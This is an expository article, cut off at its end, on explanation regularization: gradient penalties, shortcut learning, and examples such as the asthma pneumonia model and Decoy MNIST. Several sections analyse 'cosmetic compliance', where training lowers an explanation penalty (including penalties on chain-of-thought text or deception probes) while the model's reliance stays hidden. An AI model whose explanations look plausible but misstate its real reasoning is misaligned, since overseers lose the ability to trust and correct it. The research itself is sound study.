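# Mechanism-targeted and text-targeted explanation regularization

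## What is being trained when a model is trained on its explanation?

Explanation regularization is a family of methods that train a machine-learning model using both its output and an explanation of that output. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, defined it as optimizing a model jointly to make correct predictions and to explain them well. Some later researchers call it explanation-guided learning. The explanation can be a map of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, a set of highlighted words or a few written sentences. People who use these methods usually want to change what the model bases its answers on, not only to improve its explanations.

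Ordinary training gives them little control over those grounds. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training data. Using any input feature that helps predict the right answer lowers the loss, whether or not a person would accept that feature as a reason.

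### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the models, a rule learner that produces readable if-then rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

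The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86 (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients. The rule learner had learned that asthma lowers risk, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could inspect them to see what else they had learned. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but its score is a weighted sum of features, so the pattern could be fixed by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

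Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used this case to motivate penalties on explanations. (They gave the target as hospital readmission, which belongs to the other case study in the 2015 paper. The pneumonia models predicted death.)

A standard test would not have caught the problem. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 9,847 of the patients, the asthma pattern appeared again. The 4,352 patients they held out for testing came from the same records and had the same kind of care, so the asthma rule makes predictions for them more accurate.

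Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, called such decision rules shortcuts: they do well on test data from the same source as the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. The feature behind such a rule, here asthma, is a shortcut feature. Their examples include an image classifier that failed on cows away from grass and a pneumonia detector for X-rays that did poorly on scans from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Exposing a shortcut requires a shifted test set, in which the shortcut feature no longer predicts the label or which comes from a different source than the training data. Collecting much more data does not by itself remove shortcuts, and large models have them too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 spurious patterns in questions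 about images, tested 15 large vision-language models on them, and found that even state-of-the-art models frequently relied on them.

### Reliance and the explanation of it

Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature of the input would change the model's output. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a close relative of this idea an exact form. Take a model $f$ and scramble one feature across the data set, so that each case keeps its own label and its other features but gets this feature from some other case. Their "model reliance" is then

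$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the feature intact}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature is replaced with noise. The ratio measures change in the model's error, although reliance ordinarily refers to change in its output. Fisher and colleagues also stress that many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features, so a low loss on the answers does not show which features a model relies on.

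Measuring reliance directly means running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which takes a lot of compute to do for every feature of every input. An attribution is a set of scores, computed from the model, that estimate how much each part of the input mattered to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it as a vector $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction relative to a neutral baseline input, such as a black image. The input gradient is a simpler attribution that needs no baseline. It is the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, and it is large where a small change to the feature would change the output a lot. Both kinds of score can misstate how much the model relies on a feature.

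A human rationale is the part of an input, or the written reasons, that a person gives to justify a label. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that the annotator who labels a document should also highlight the evidence for the label. For images, the rationale can be a mask over the object.

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. They imagine a text classifier with a heat map that marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users who trust the more plausible-looking maps will make better decisions,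 even though the maps don't reflect how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation approximates the model's process and loses information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both definitions and the graded view.

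The biggest problem they raise for training is that people cannot judge faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with a human rationale therefore measures plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often quantify plausibility this way, by how closely the model's highlights resemble human ones. Many explanation penalties make the same comparison.

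### The objective, and where it attaches

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, wrote the general objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,e)}\big[S\big(E(C_\theta,x),\,e\big)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the classifier $C_\theta$, and the first term is the ordinary loss on its answers. For an input $x$ with label $y$ and human rationale $e$, the attribution method $E$ gives each word a score, and $S$ measures the distance between those scores and the rationale. The explanation loss is the average of this distance over the training data. The number $\lambda\geq 0$ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the answer loss.

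Choosing $\lambda$ is hard. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tried nine values between 0.001 and 10 and chose the one with the highest F1 score, a measure of classification quality, on validation data. But if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this method favours a model that keeps the shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommended raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are roughly equal in size.

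Everyone who uses the objective has to assume that a low explanation loss means a change in how the model makes its decision. *ER-Test* (2022) expresses this as a hope that the model will solve the task in a manner that follows human reasoning. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour as well. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) likewise assumes a truthful explanation method. The method has to remain faithful throughout training, which is a strong assumption. A method that is faithful on ordinary models may stop being faithful once its output enters the loss, because gradient descent will follow any change of weights that lowers the loss, including one that breaks the link between explanation and behaviour.

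How easily the link breaks depends on where the explanation loss attaches. Researchers have tried or proposed several places:

- Input gradients. Ross and colleagues penalised the gradient on features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant.
- Attention weights, the numbers by which a transformer (the network design behind current language models) mixes information from different words. Ferreira and colleagues trained the attention weights of the top layer to match highlighted words.
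- Highlighted words that a separate component selects. *REFER* (2023) trains such an extractor to match human highlights, alongside the model that does the task.
- Written text, such as a sentence of justification or a chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer.
- Internal activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Ross suggested regularizing abstract concepts that emerge there, and a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as deception from the activations, can also supply a score to train on.

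A mechanism-targeted penalty acts on a quantity derived from the computation that produces the answer, such as an input gradient, while a text-targeted penalty acts on what a reader sees, such as highlights or a written rationale. With either kind, training can end in cosmetic compliance, where the penalty falls but the model relies on the same features as before.

### A display with its own weights

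A made-up pneumonia model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let $x_1$ measure how ill a patient is, and let $x_2$ be 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes a margin

$$m=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

and recommends admission when $m$ is positive. Suppose that training on hospital records has settled at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-2$. A patient with $x_1=1$ and no asthma gets $m=1$ and a bed. The same patient with asthma gets $m=-1$ and goes home. The weight $w_2$ is the model's reliance on asthma: switching $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the margin by 2.

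Next to the classifier sits a display with its own weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, which appear on the doctor's screen as the importance of each feature. At the start the display is accurate, with $v_1=1$ and $v_2=-2$. The developers know that asthma should not lower a patient's risk, so they continue training with a penalty on the displayed importance of asthma:

$$L=L_{\text{ans}}(w_1,w_2)+\lambda v_2^2.$$

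Gradient descent moves each weight against the derivative of $L$ with respect to that weight. For the two asthma weights the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{ans}}}{\partial w_2},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_2}=2\lambda v_2.$$

The penalty does not appear in the first, so the classifier's weights stay where the answer loss put them, as they would with $\lambda=0$. With a step size $\eta$, each step multiplies $v_2$ by $1-2\eta\lambda$, so if $\eta\lambda=0.1$, twenty steps shrink it from −2 to about −0.02. The asthmatic patient still goes home, but the doctor now reads on the screen that asthma had almost no effect on the decision, which makes the display more plausible and less faithful. A larger $\lambda$, within the range where training is stable, only shrinks $v_2$ faster.

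A penalty on the input gradient directly changes the weight that determines the decision. In this model $\partial m/\partial x_2=w_2$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$ and its derivative with respect to $w_2$ is $2\lambda w_2$. Training moves $w_2$ toward zero until the rising answer loss balances the penalty. If $w_1$ stays at 1, the asthmatic patient gets a bed as soon as $w_2$ rises above −1. This is close to the repair researchers could make by hand in the logistic regression.

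Some real systems resemble the separate display. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an additional generator learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decision, and they point out that nothing guarantees the text is faithful. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) instead uses highlights to train the classifier itself. It models an annotator who knows the right weights for the classifier and uses them, with some randomness, to choose highlights. Each highlight is then evidence about the classifier's weights, so learning from highlights can change its decisions.

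Many neural networks fall somewhere in between, because the part that answers and the part that explains share weights. Suppose one shared weight $u$ processes the asthma feature, with $w_2=au$ in the classifier and $v_2=bu$ in the display. The penalty $\lambda(bu)^2$ now has derivative $2\lambda b^2u$ with respect to $u$, so it can affect the decision. But training can also shrink $b$, which belongs to the display alone, or enlarge $a$ to make up for a smaller $u$. If the answer loss is lowest at $w_2=-2$, then the total loss is lowest at $b=0$ with $au=-2$, which is cosmetic compliance again. Sharing can change the path of training and the point where a finite run stops, but in this example it does not change the minimum.

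Some evidence suggests that sharing matters in language models. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model to describe how its answer would change after an edit to the prompt, such as the removal of a hint. The training descriptions are true of the original model, and a second term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour close to the original. The behaviour still shifts somewhat, and the trained model's descriptions track its new behaviour even though the training descriptions stayed fixed. This shows that explanations follow behaviour in this setting, but it doesn't establish that behaviour follows explanations, which is what a developer who penalises explanations needs.

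### Which is easier to change?

So the outcome depends on whether training can more easily change the explanation or the reliance. In the two-feature example, changing the explanation adds no loss, while reducing the reliance raises the answer loss by however much the shortcut had lowered it, which varies from task to task. Fisher and colleagues offer a way to think about this increase, which is to find the lowest reliance on the feature among all models in some class whose expected loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of a good reference model's. If the lowest value is near 1, some accurate model does without the feature, and a penalty can push training toward it with little increase in answer loss. If every accurate model relies heavily on the feature, because nothing else in the records carries the same information, each reduction in reliance means more errors on the training data.

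Even a penalty on gradients can change a model's explanation much more than its decisions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background correlated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. Penalties that steered input gradients toward the clothing raised its share of attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy with the shortcut randomised rose by at most 1.6 points on average, even though the researchers had chosen each $\lambda$ by its accuracy on that same test, which should have biased this result upward. Because they had built the images themselves, they had masks of the clothing. Using these masks to change the training images, instead of penalising the attributions, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

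## How does an input-gradient penalty change what a model relies on?

Researchers usually compare new explanation penalties with the one Ross and colleagues published in 2017. Their method keeps the network's architecture unchanged and adds one term to the training loss, which penalizes the input gradients of features an annotator has marked as irrelevant.

### The loss, term by term

Take $N$ training examples with $D$ features each, and $K$ possible labels. The network gives label $k$ the probability $\hat y_{nk}$ on example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The loss is

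$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}.$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The last is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. It treats all features alike, and Ross and colleagues kept it weak, at $\lambda_2=0.0001$.

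The middle term contains the human input, a mask $A$ of zeros and ones with one entry for every feature of every example. An entry $A_{nd}=1$ means that feature $d$ should be irrelevant to the answer on example $n$. Because the mask can differ between examples, it can cover a shortcut whose position changes, such as a mark in a different corner of each image. Entries of 0 add no penalty, so an annotator can leave most of the data unmarked. A mask of all ones penalises every input gradient, which Drucker and Le Cun tried in 1992 as a general way to improve performance on new data.

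The mask marks only irrelevant features, although human rationales usually mark relevant ones. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients on relevant features but decided against it for two reasons. First, far from the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the model switches from one label to another), a good model's gradients should be small even on relevant features, because no small change would alter the answer. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

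That choice means an annotator can't specify the direction of a feature's effect. Asthma should raise a pneumonia patient's admission score, but the mask can only push its effect toward zero. Ross and colleagues left directional penalties to future work.

A soft penalty also has an advantage over deleting the marked features. Human masks are often imprecise, and the penalty lets the model keep using a marked feature if the answers depend on it heavily enough. Another option is to alter the irrelevant features at random during training, but someone must then choose sensible alterations for each domain.

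Gradients also had the advantage of speed. Training needs an explanation of every example at every pass through the data. LIME, a popular method at the time, explains each prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. On the researchers' laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds for one small image, while the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, explaining all 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, once would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with input gradients.

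### The penalty with two classes

The sum of log probabilities inside the middle term looks odd at first, since nobody reads a classifier's output that way. With two classes it reduces to something simple. Let $m$ be the margin, as in the pneumonia model, and let $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$ be the probability of the first label. Then

$$\frac{d}{dm}\log p=1-p,\qquad \frac{d}{dm}\log(1-p)=-p,$$

and the two add up to $1-2p$. By the chain rule, the penalty on a marked feature $x_d$ is

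$$\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]\Big)^2=(1-2p)^2\Big(\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2.$$

So the penalty is the squared gradient of the margin, times a factor that depends on the model's confidence. The factor is 0 at $p=0.5$ and approaches 1 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Two more obvious choices behave differently. One could penalise the gradient of the probability itself, or of the log probability of whichever label the model predicts. Each of these also equals the squared gradient of the margin times a factor:

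| Penalised gradient | Factor at $p=0.5$ | at $p=0.9$ | at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability, $p$ | 0.0625 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 |
| log probability of the predicted label | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| summed log probabilities | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

With either of the first two versions, most of the penalty could disappear when a model becomes very confident, and a good shortcut makes a model very confident. The summed version stays strong in that case. Ross and colleagues chose it because they found that log probabilities worked better than probabilities, and that the sum was slightly more stable than the predicted label's log probability. They also call these last two comparable, so the difference may be smaller in practice than the table suggests.

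With $K > 2$ classes, the sum still has zero gradient when the model gives every label the same probability. In slides for a 2017 talk, Ross and colleagues interpret the sum as a distance from total uncertainty. Up to sign, it equals $K$ times the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction. The penalty therefore limits how far a marked feature can move the model away from a uniform guess.

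In the two-feature pneumonia model, $m=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the gradient of the margin with respect to asthma is $w_2$ for every patient. The penalty is

$$\lambda_1\,w_2^2\sum_n(1-2p_n)^2,$$

which is weight decay aimed at one weight, with a strength that depends on the patients. It applies to patients without asthma as well, because the gradient measures how their score would change if $x_2$ changed. At the starting weights $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-2$, a patient with $x_1=1$ and no asthma has $p=0.73$ and contributes a factor of 0.21. A much sicker patient with $x_1=5$ and no asthma contributes 0.97. A patient with $x_1=2$ and asthma sits exactly on the decision boundary, at $m=0$, and contributes nothing, although asthma matters a lot to that patient's case: without it the margin would be 2. In a linear model this gap does no harm, because all patients share $w_2$ and the others shrink it.

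Because of the factor $(1-2p)^2$, training can also lower the penalty by pulling every prediction toward 0.5. The answer loss counteracts this, since an example at $p=0.5$ has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The penalty's gradient through $p$ is also proportional to $w_2^2$, while its direct gradient with respect to $w_2$ is proportional to $w_2$, so the direct gradient dominates as $w_2$ gets small.

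### Differentiating through a gradient

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the whole loss with respect to the weights, and the middle term contains a derivative with respect to the inputs. The software first computes the output, then works backward through the network to get the input gradient and builds the penalty from it. Then it works backward again, through both computations, to find how each weight affects the penalty. Researchers call this double backpropagation.

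A network with one hidden layer is enough to see which weights receive a signal. Let

$$m=\sum_j c_j\max(0,\;q_jx_1+r_jx_2+b_j),$$

where each hidden unit $j$ is active when the expression inside the brackets is positive and outputs zero otherwise. (Units of this kind are called ReLUs.) The gradient of the margin with respect to asthma is

$$g=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}c_jr_j,$$

and for an active unit the derivatives of the penalty $\lambda g^2$ are $2\lambda g\,c_j$ with respect to $r_j$ and $2\lambda g\,r_j$ with respect to $c_j$. Those are the same weights that carry asthma's influence to the answer, so the penalty has no separate display to adjust. The sum $g$ does cover only the units that are active for this patient, though, so it describes the model only close to this patient's values.

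The biases $b_j$ affect $g$ only by determining which units are active, so a small change in a bias usually leaves $g$ unchanged. When a unit switches on or off, $g$ jumps. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes these discontinuities for ReLU networks in general and argues that they cause little trouble in practice. In the loss of Ross and colleagues, the biases still get some training signal through the confidence factor $(1-2p)^2$.

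The second backward pass takes a lot of memory on large networks. According to *Interpretations are useful*, even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed, because training must store the gradients of every layer as well as its activations. In the paper's experiments on photographs of skin lesions, the penalty forced the batch size down to 16.

The remaining choice is $\lambda_1$. Ross and colleagues' rule is to choose it so that the answer and explanation terms are about equal in size at the start of training. An error of a factor of ten made no significant difference to accuracy. The rule led them to $\lambda_1=1000$ in most experiments, but that value is not a useful default elsewhere, because the size of the gradients depends on the data and the network. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the answer term becomes negligible and the model does no better than random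 guessing, as expected, since the penalty is zero for a completely uncertain model.

### Toy Color: two rules for one label

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data that a model can classify by more than one rule, to see whether the mask could control which rule the model used. Most of their experiments used a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units.

The simplest data set, Toy Color, contains 5×5-pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. Either rule alone is enough to classify every image correctly. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule in every training run. With a penalty on the input gradients at the corners, it switched to the top-row rule.

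As $\lambda_1$ or the number of annotated images increased, the largest gradients gradually moved from the corners to the top row, and over a wide range of intermediate values the network used a mixture of the two rules. A full switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every batch contained annotated images. So a developer who knows the shortcut may not need to annotate many images.

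However, the switch is weak evidence about what the network relies on. The test images obey the same two rules, so accuracy doesn't reveal which one a network uses. The researchers identified the rule from the input gradients, which the penalty itself acts on.

A second experiment on the same images is more convincing because it measures accuracy. With a mask over everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 training images, whereas without a mask it needed almost 10,000. A penalty that only changed how the gradients looked would not have made the corner rule so much easier to learn. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since there are 24 ways for three pixels to have different colours but only 4 ways for four corners to match.

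### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer: breaking the shortcut

Decoy MNIST adds a shortcut to the training images that fails on the test images. Each image has a grey square, four pixels by four, in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the square's shade is $255-25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade is random.

On ordinary MNIST, the network's accuracy was 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images. With the squares added to the images, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. The network misclassified one test image of a 7 as a 3, and both LIME and the input gradients attributed the error to the square. Ross and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty on its input gradients inside a mask covering the squares, and test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

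This is much better evidence of changed reliance than the gradients in Toy Color, because the test doesn't involve gradients. A network that still based its answers on the shade would make mistakes whenever the shade was wrong, whatever its gradients looked like. If the penalty had affected only a separate display, accuracy would have stayed at 55%. In his 2018 thesis, Ross concludes from these experiments that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions", which seems right for Decoy MNIST.

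Other researchers have repeated the result. *Interpretations are useful* reports averages of 60.1% without a penalty and 99.0% with the input-gradient penalty, over thirty runs. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), a network with the penalty scored 98.8%, the same as a network trained on images without squares. On pictures of clothing, the network with the penalty scored 89.4% and the one trained without squares scored 89.1%.

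Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) fixed the main weakness of Toy Color in the same way in *Right for Better Reasons*. They added a patch to each training image at a random position, with a colour that depended on the label. An unpenalised network classified every training image correctly but did no better than chance on the test images. When the gradient penalty covered every pixel that neither intended rule uses, the network learned to classify the test images, but it took many more passes through the data than with the variant Shao and colleagues proposed.

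The second test by Ross and colleagues used tabular data. They combined two well-known data sets, one of iris flower measurements and one of breast tumour measurements, so that each of 100 examples described both a flower and a tumour. Either half was enough to predict the label. The network averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, and 81% when the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test examples. With those four features masked in training, accuracy was nearly identical with and without them.

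On Iris-Cancer, two explanation methods disagreed about an unpenalised network. The input gradients were large on the flower features, but LIME found only one important feature, from the tumour data. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower features were removed, which shows that the network relied on them, as the gradients indicated. Without that test, a developer would have had no way to choose between the two explanations.

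Accuracy on a shifted test set can miss reliance too. It reveals reliance on a feature only when changing the feature changes the predicted label, so the grey square could still slightly affect a network's probabilities without being detected. It also tests only the shortcut whose link to the label the experimenters changed.

These were favourable conditions. The digit was always legible, and a network trained without any squares did nearly as well on its training data (98%) as one that used them (99.6%). Giving up the shortcut therefore raised the answer loss very little. The researchers had also placed the squares themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mask. But exact masks are not sufficient, since Dembinsky and colleagues also had them and their gradient penalties barely raised accuracy.

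### Finding another explanation without a mask

Developers often don't know what the shortcut is. For such cases, Ross and colleagues proposed find-another-explanation, a procedure that builds the masks from the model's own gradients.

The researchers train the first network with no mask. They then compute its input gradients on all the training data and mask every component at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one, which is usually 2 to 5% of them. A second network trains with this mask, so it has to rely on something else. Its largest gradients are added to the mask for a third network, and the process repeats until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. This produces a set of models that fit the data for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. The method is a practical way to explore the many nearly equally accurate models that Fisher and colleagues described.

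On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. No good rule remained for the third, so its predictions were guesses. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy reached on ordinary MNIST, although no annotations marked the squares. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements, and later networks did better on the test set without those measurements.

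Someone who knows which reasons are acceptable still has to look at the explanations, because the procedure does not identify the right model. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy than the first, so choosing the model with the highest training accuracy would have kept the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, some of the last networks in the series relied on the squares again. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high from one network to the next, but test accuracy was unstable.

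It can also fail at the first step. Ross gives the example of points on a plane, with one class in the upper right quarter and the other in the lower left. Either a vertical or a horizontal line separates them perfectly. But the first network tends to learn a diagonal boundary, where both coordinates have large gradients, so the mask covers both and the next network is penalised equally for using either. Ross instead trains the two networks at the same time and penalises the squared cosine similarity of their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. One network then learned a vertical boundary and the other a horizontal one.

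### Later versions

Most later methods kept the form of the loss but replaced the input gradient with another attribution. *Interpretations are useful* used contextual decomposition, which separates a chosen group of features' contribution to the output from everything else during the forward pass, so training needs no second derivative. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) penalised expected gradients, another attribution, and argued that contextual decomposition needs custom rules for each type of layer, which may rule out its use in attention-based networks.

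Shao and colleagues multiplied the input gradient by a simplified influence function, an estimate of how altering a feature of a training example would change the model's weights. On Decoy MNIST, their method took 9 minutes, compared with 7 for the plain gradient penalty, but it reached good test accuracy in far fewer passes through the data. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* includes Decoy MNIST among its tests and reports accuracy 6 points higher on average than earlier methods. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalize the squared attribution of a concept inside the network, such as an applicant's gender in a system that screens résumés. The network may still represent the concept, but its output should not change when the concept does.

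Contextual decomposition can also score a pixel separately from its interactions with other pixels, which helps when no mask can isolate the shortcut. In one experiment in *Interpretations are useful*, the colour of a handwritten digit indicated its label in training, and the test images had the colours inverted. No mask could isolate the colour because the same pixels also carried the digit's shape. The network classified 0.2% of the test images correctly with the input-gradient penalty, the same as with no penalty, and 31.0% with contextual decomposition.

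## Can a gradient penalty be satisfied while the reliance stays?

An input gradient describes a model only at one input and very close to it. A small example shows how much that leaves open. Suppose a classifier's margin depends on a masked feature $x_2$ as

$$m(x_2)=6\,(3x_2^2-2x_2^3)-3,$$

and every example in the data has $x_2=0$ or $x_2=1$. The gradient is $36x_2(1-x_2)$, which is zero at both values. But the margin is −3 at $x_2=0$ and 3 at $x_2=1$, so switching the feature moves the probability of the first label from about 0.05 to about 0.95. The gradient penalty is exactly zero for this model, however large $\lambda_1$ is, and the model still relies heavily on the feature that the mask marks as irrelevant.

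All of the change happens between 0 and 1, where there are no training examples. A linear model can't do this, since its gradient is the same everywhere, which is why the penalty had to reduce the reliance in the two-feature pneumonia model. But two hidden ReLU units are enough:

$$m(x_2)=6\max(0,\,2x_2-0.5)-6\max(0,\,2x_2-1.5)-3.$$

Neither unit is active at $x_2=0$, and both are active at $x_2=1$, where their slopes cancel. The margins are −3 and 3, as before. The penalty also does not push training away from this solution, because the derivative of $\lambda g^2$ with respect to any weight contains the factor $g$, which is zero on all the data.

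So compliance can be cosmetic even without a separate display. In this network, the penalty acts on the same weights that produce the answer, yet the reliance remains. Many real shortcuts also take only a few values, such as whether a patient has asthma or whether a scan contains a metal token. But networks don't always end up in flat spots like these, since the penalty worked on the original Decoy MNIST, where the grey squares had only ten shades in training.

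### Smoothness between the training points

If a model's gradient changes slowly, its margin can't change much between two points where the gradient is zero. Suppose the gradient is zero at $x_2=0$ and $x_2=1$, and its rate of change never exceeds $L$ in size. Then the gradient can reach at most $L/2$ halfway, and the margin can change by at most $L/4$. With $L=2.4$, switching the feature changes the margin by at most 0.6. The cubic above has $L=36$, and switching the feature changes its margin by 6.

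Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, made a similar argument with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that one can update on data. Its length scale for a feature sets how far one has to move along that feature before the function can change much. They took a regression task with two features, where the second is the shortcut, and updated the process on the labels and on the information that $\partial f/\partial x_2=0$ at every training point. This amounts to a gradient penalty that training has satisfied perfectly. For a change of size $\delta$ in the shortcut feature, they derived

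$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\geq\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ omits constants, and $\alpha/\beta$ is the average of one over the squared length scale. The function therefore keeps responding to the shortcut unless $\alpha/\beta$ is very small, that is, unless the function is very smooth. Because this is a lower bound, it suggests that smoothness is necessary but does not prove that it is enough. The derivation also assumes that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to every training point.

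Heo and colleagues also analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Even if its gradients on the masked features are exactly zero at the training points, their bound on how much the output can change grows with the squared size of the weights and with the distance moved from the training point. The output can change because a unit that is off at the training point can switch on as the input moves away, as in the two-unit example. Small weights limit this change, and weight decay is the usual way to keep them small.

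But weight decay also shrinks the weights that process relevant features. A modeller who knew how smooth the model should be in each feature could smooth only the shortcut, but nobody can set smoothness separately for each feature in a deep network. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional data with the gradient penalty. Without weight decay, the decision boundary ran parallel to the shortcut axis near the training points but curved away from it elsewhere, and strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

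### Training on changed inputs

Their remedy is to change the masked features during training and require the right answer each time. The objective is

$$\sum_n \ell\big(f(x^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\leq\kappa}\ell\big(f(x^{(n)}+\epsilon\odot m^{(n)}),y^{(n)}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the answer loss, $m^{(n)}$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so that only masked features move. (The $\alpha$ here is a weight on the second term and has nothing to do with the Gaussian process.) The maximum picks the change, of at most $\kappa$ per feature, that hurts the answer most.

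The cubic model does badly on this objective if $\kappa$ is large enough. An example with $x_2=0$ and the second label has a loss of 0.05. Moving $x_2$ to 1 raises the loss to 3.05, so training pushes strongly toward flattening the whole curve. With $\kappa=0.1$ the loss rises only to 0.06, so the objective barely penalizes the model's reliance on the shortcut. The range of changes has to reach the values that the shortcut takes in other examples, or at least the steep part of the curve in between.

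Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes. One averages the loss over random noise in the masked features. Another uses gradient ascent to search for a perturbation that raises the loss, as in adversarial training. The third, interval bound propagation, passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range guaranteed to contain the outputs, then trains on the worst case in that range. The guarantee is only useful in small networks, since the ranges get too wide in large ones.

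They also proved that, with this kind of training, the response to the shortcut is at most proportional to $C$, the largest distance along the shortcut axis between any possible input and the nearest input on which the model has a low loss. Effective training makes $C$ small, so the function can keep its short length scales.

The approach has its own weakness when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a linear regression in which $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives weights

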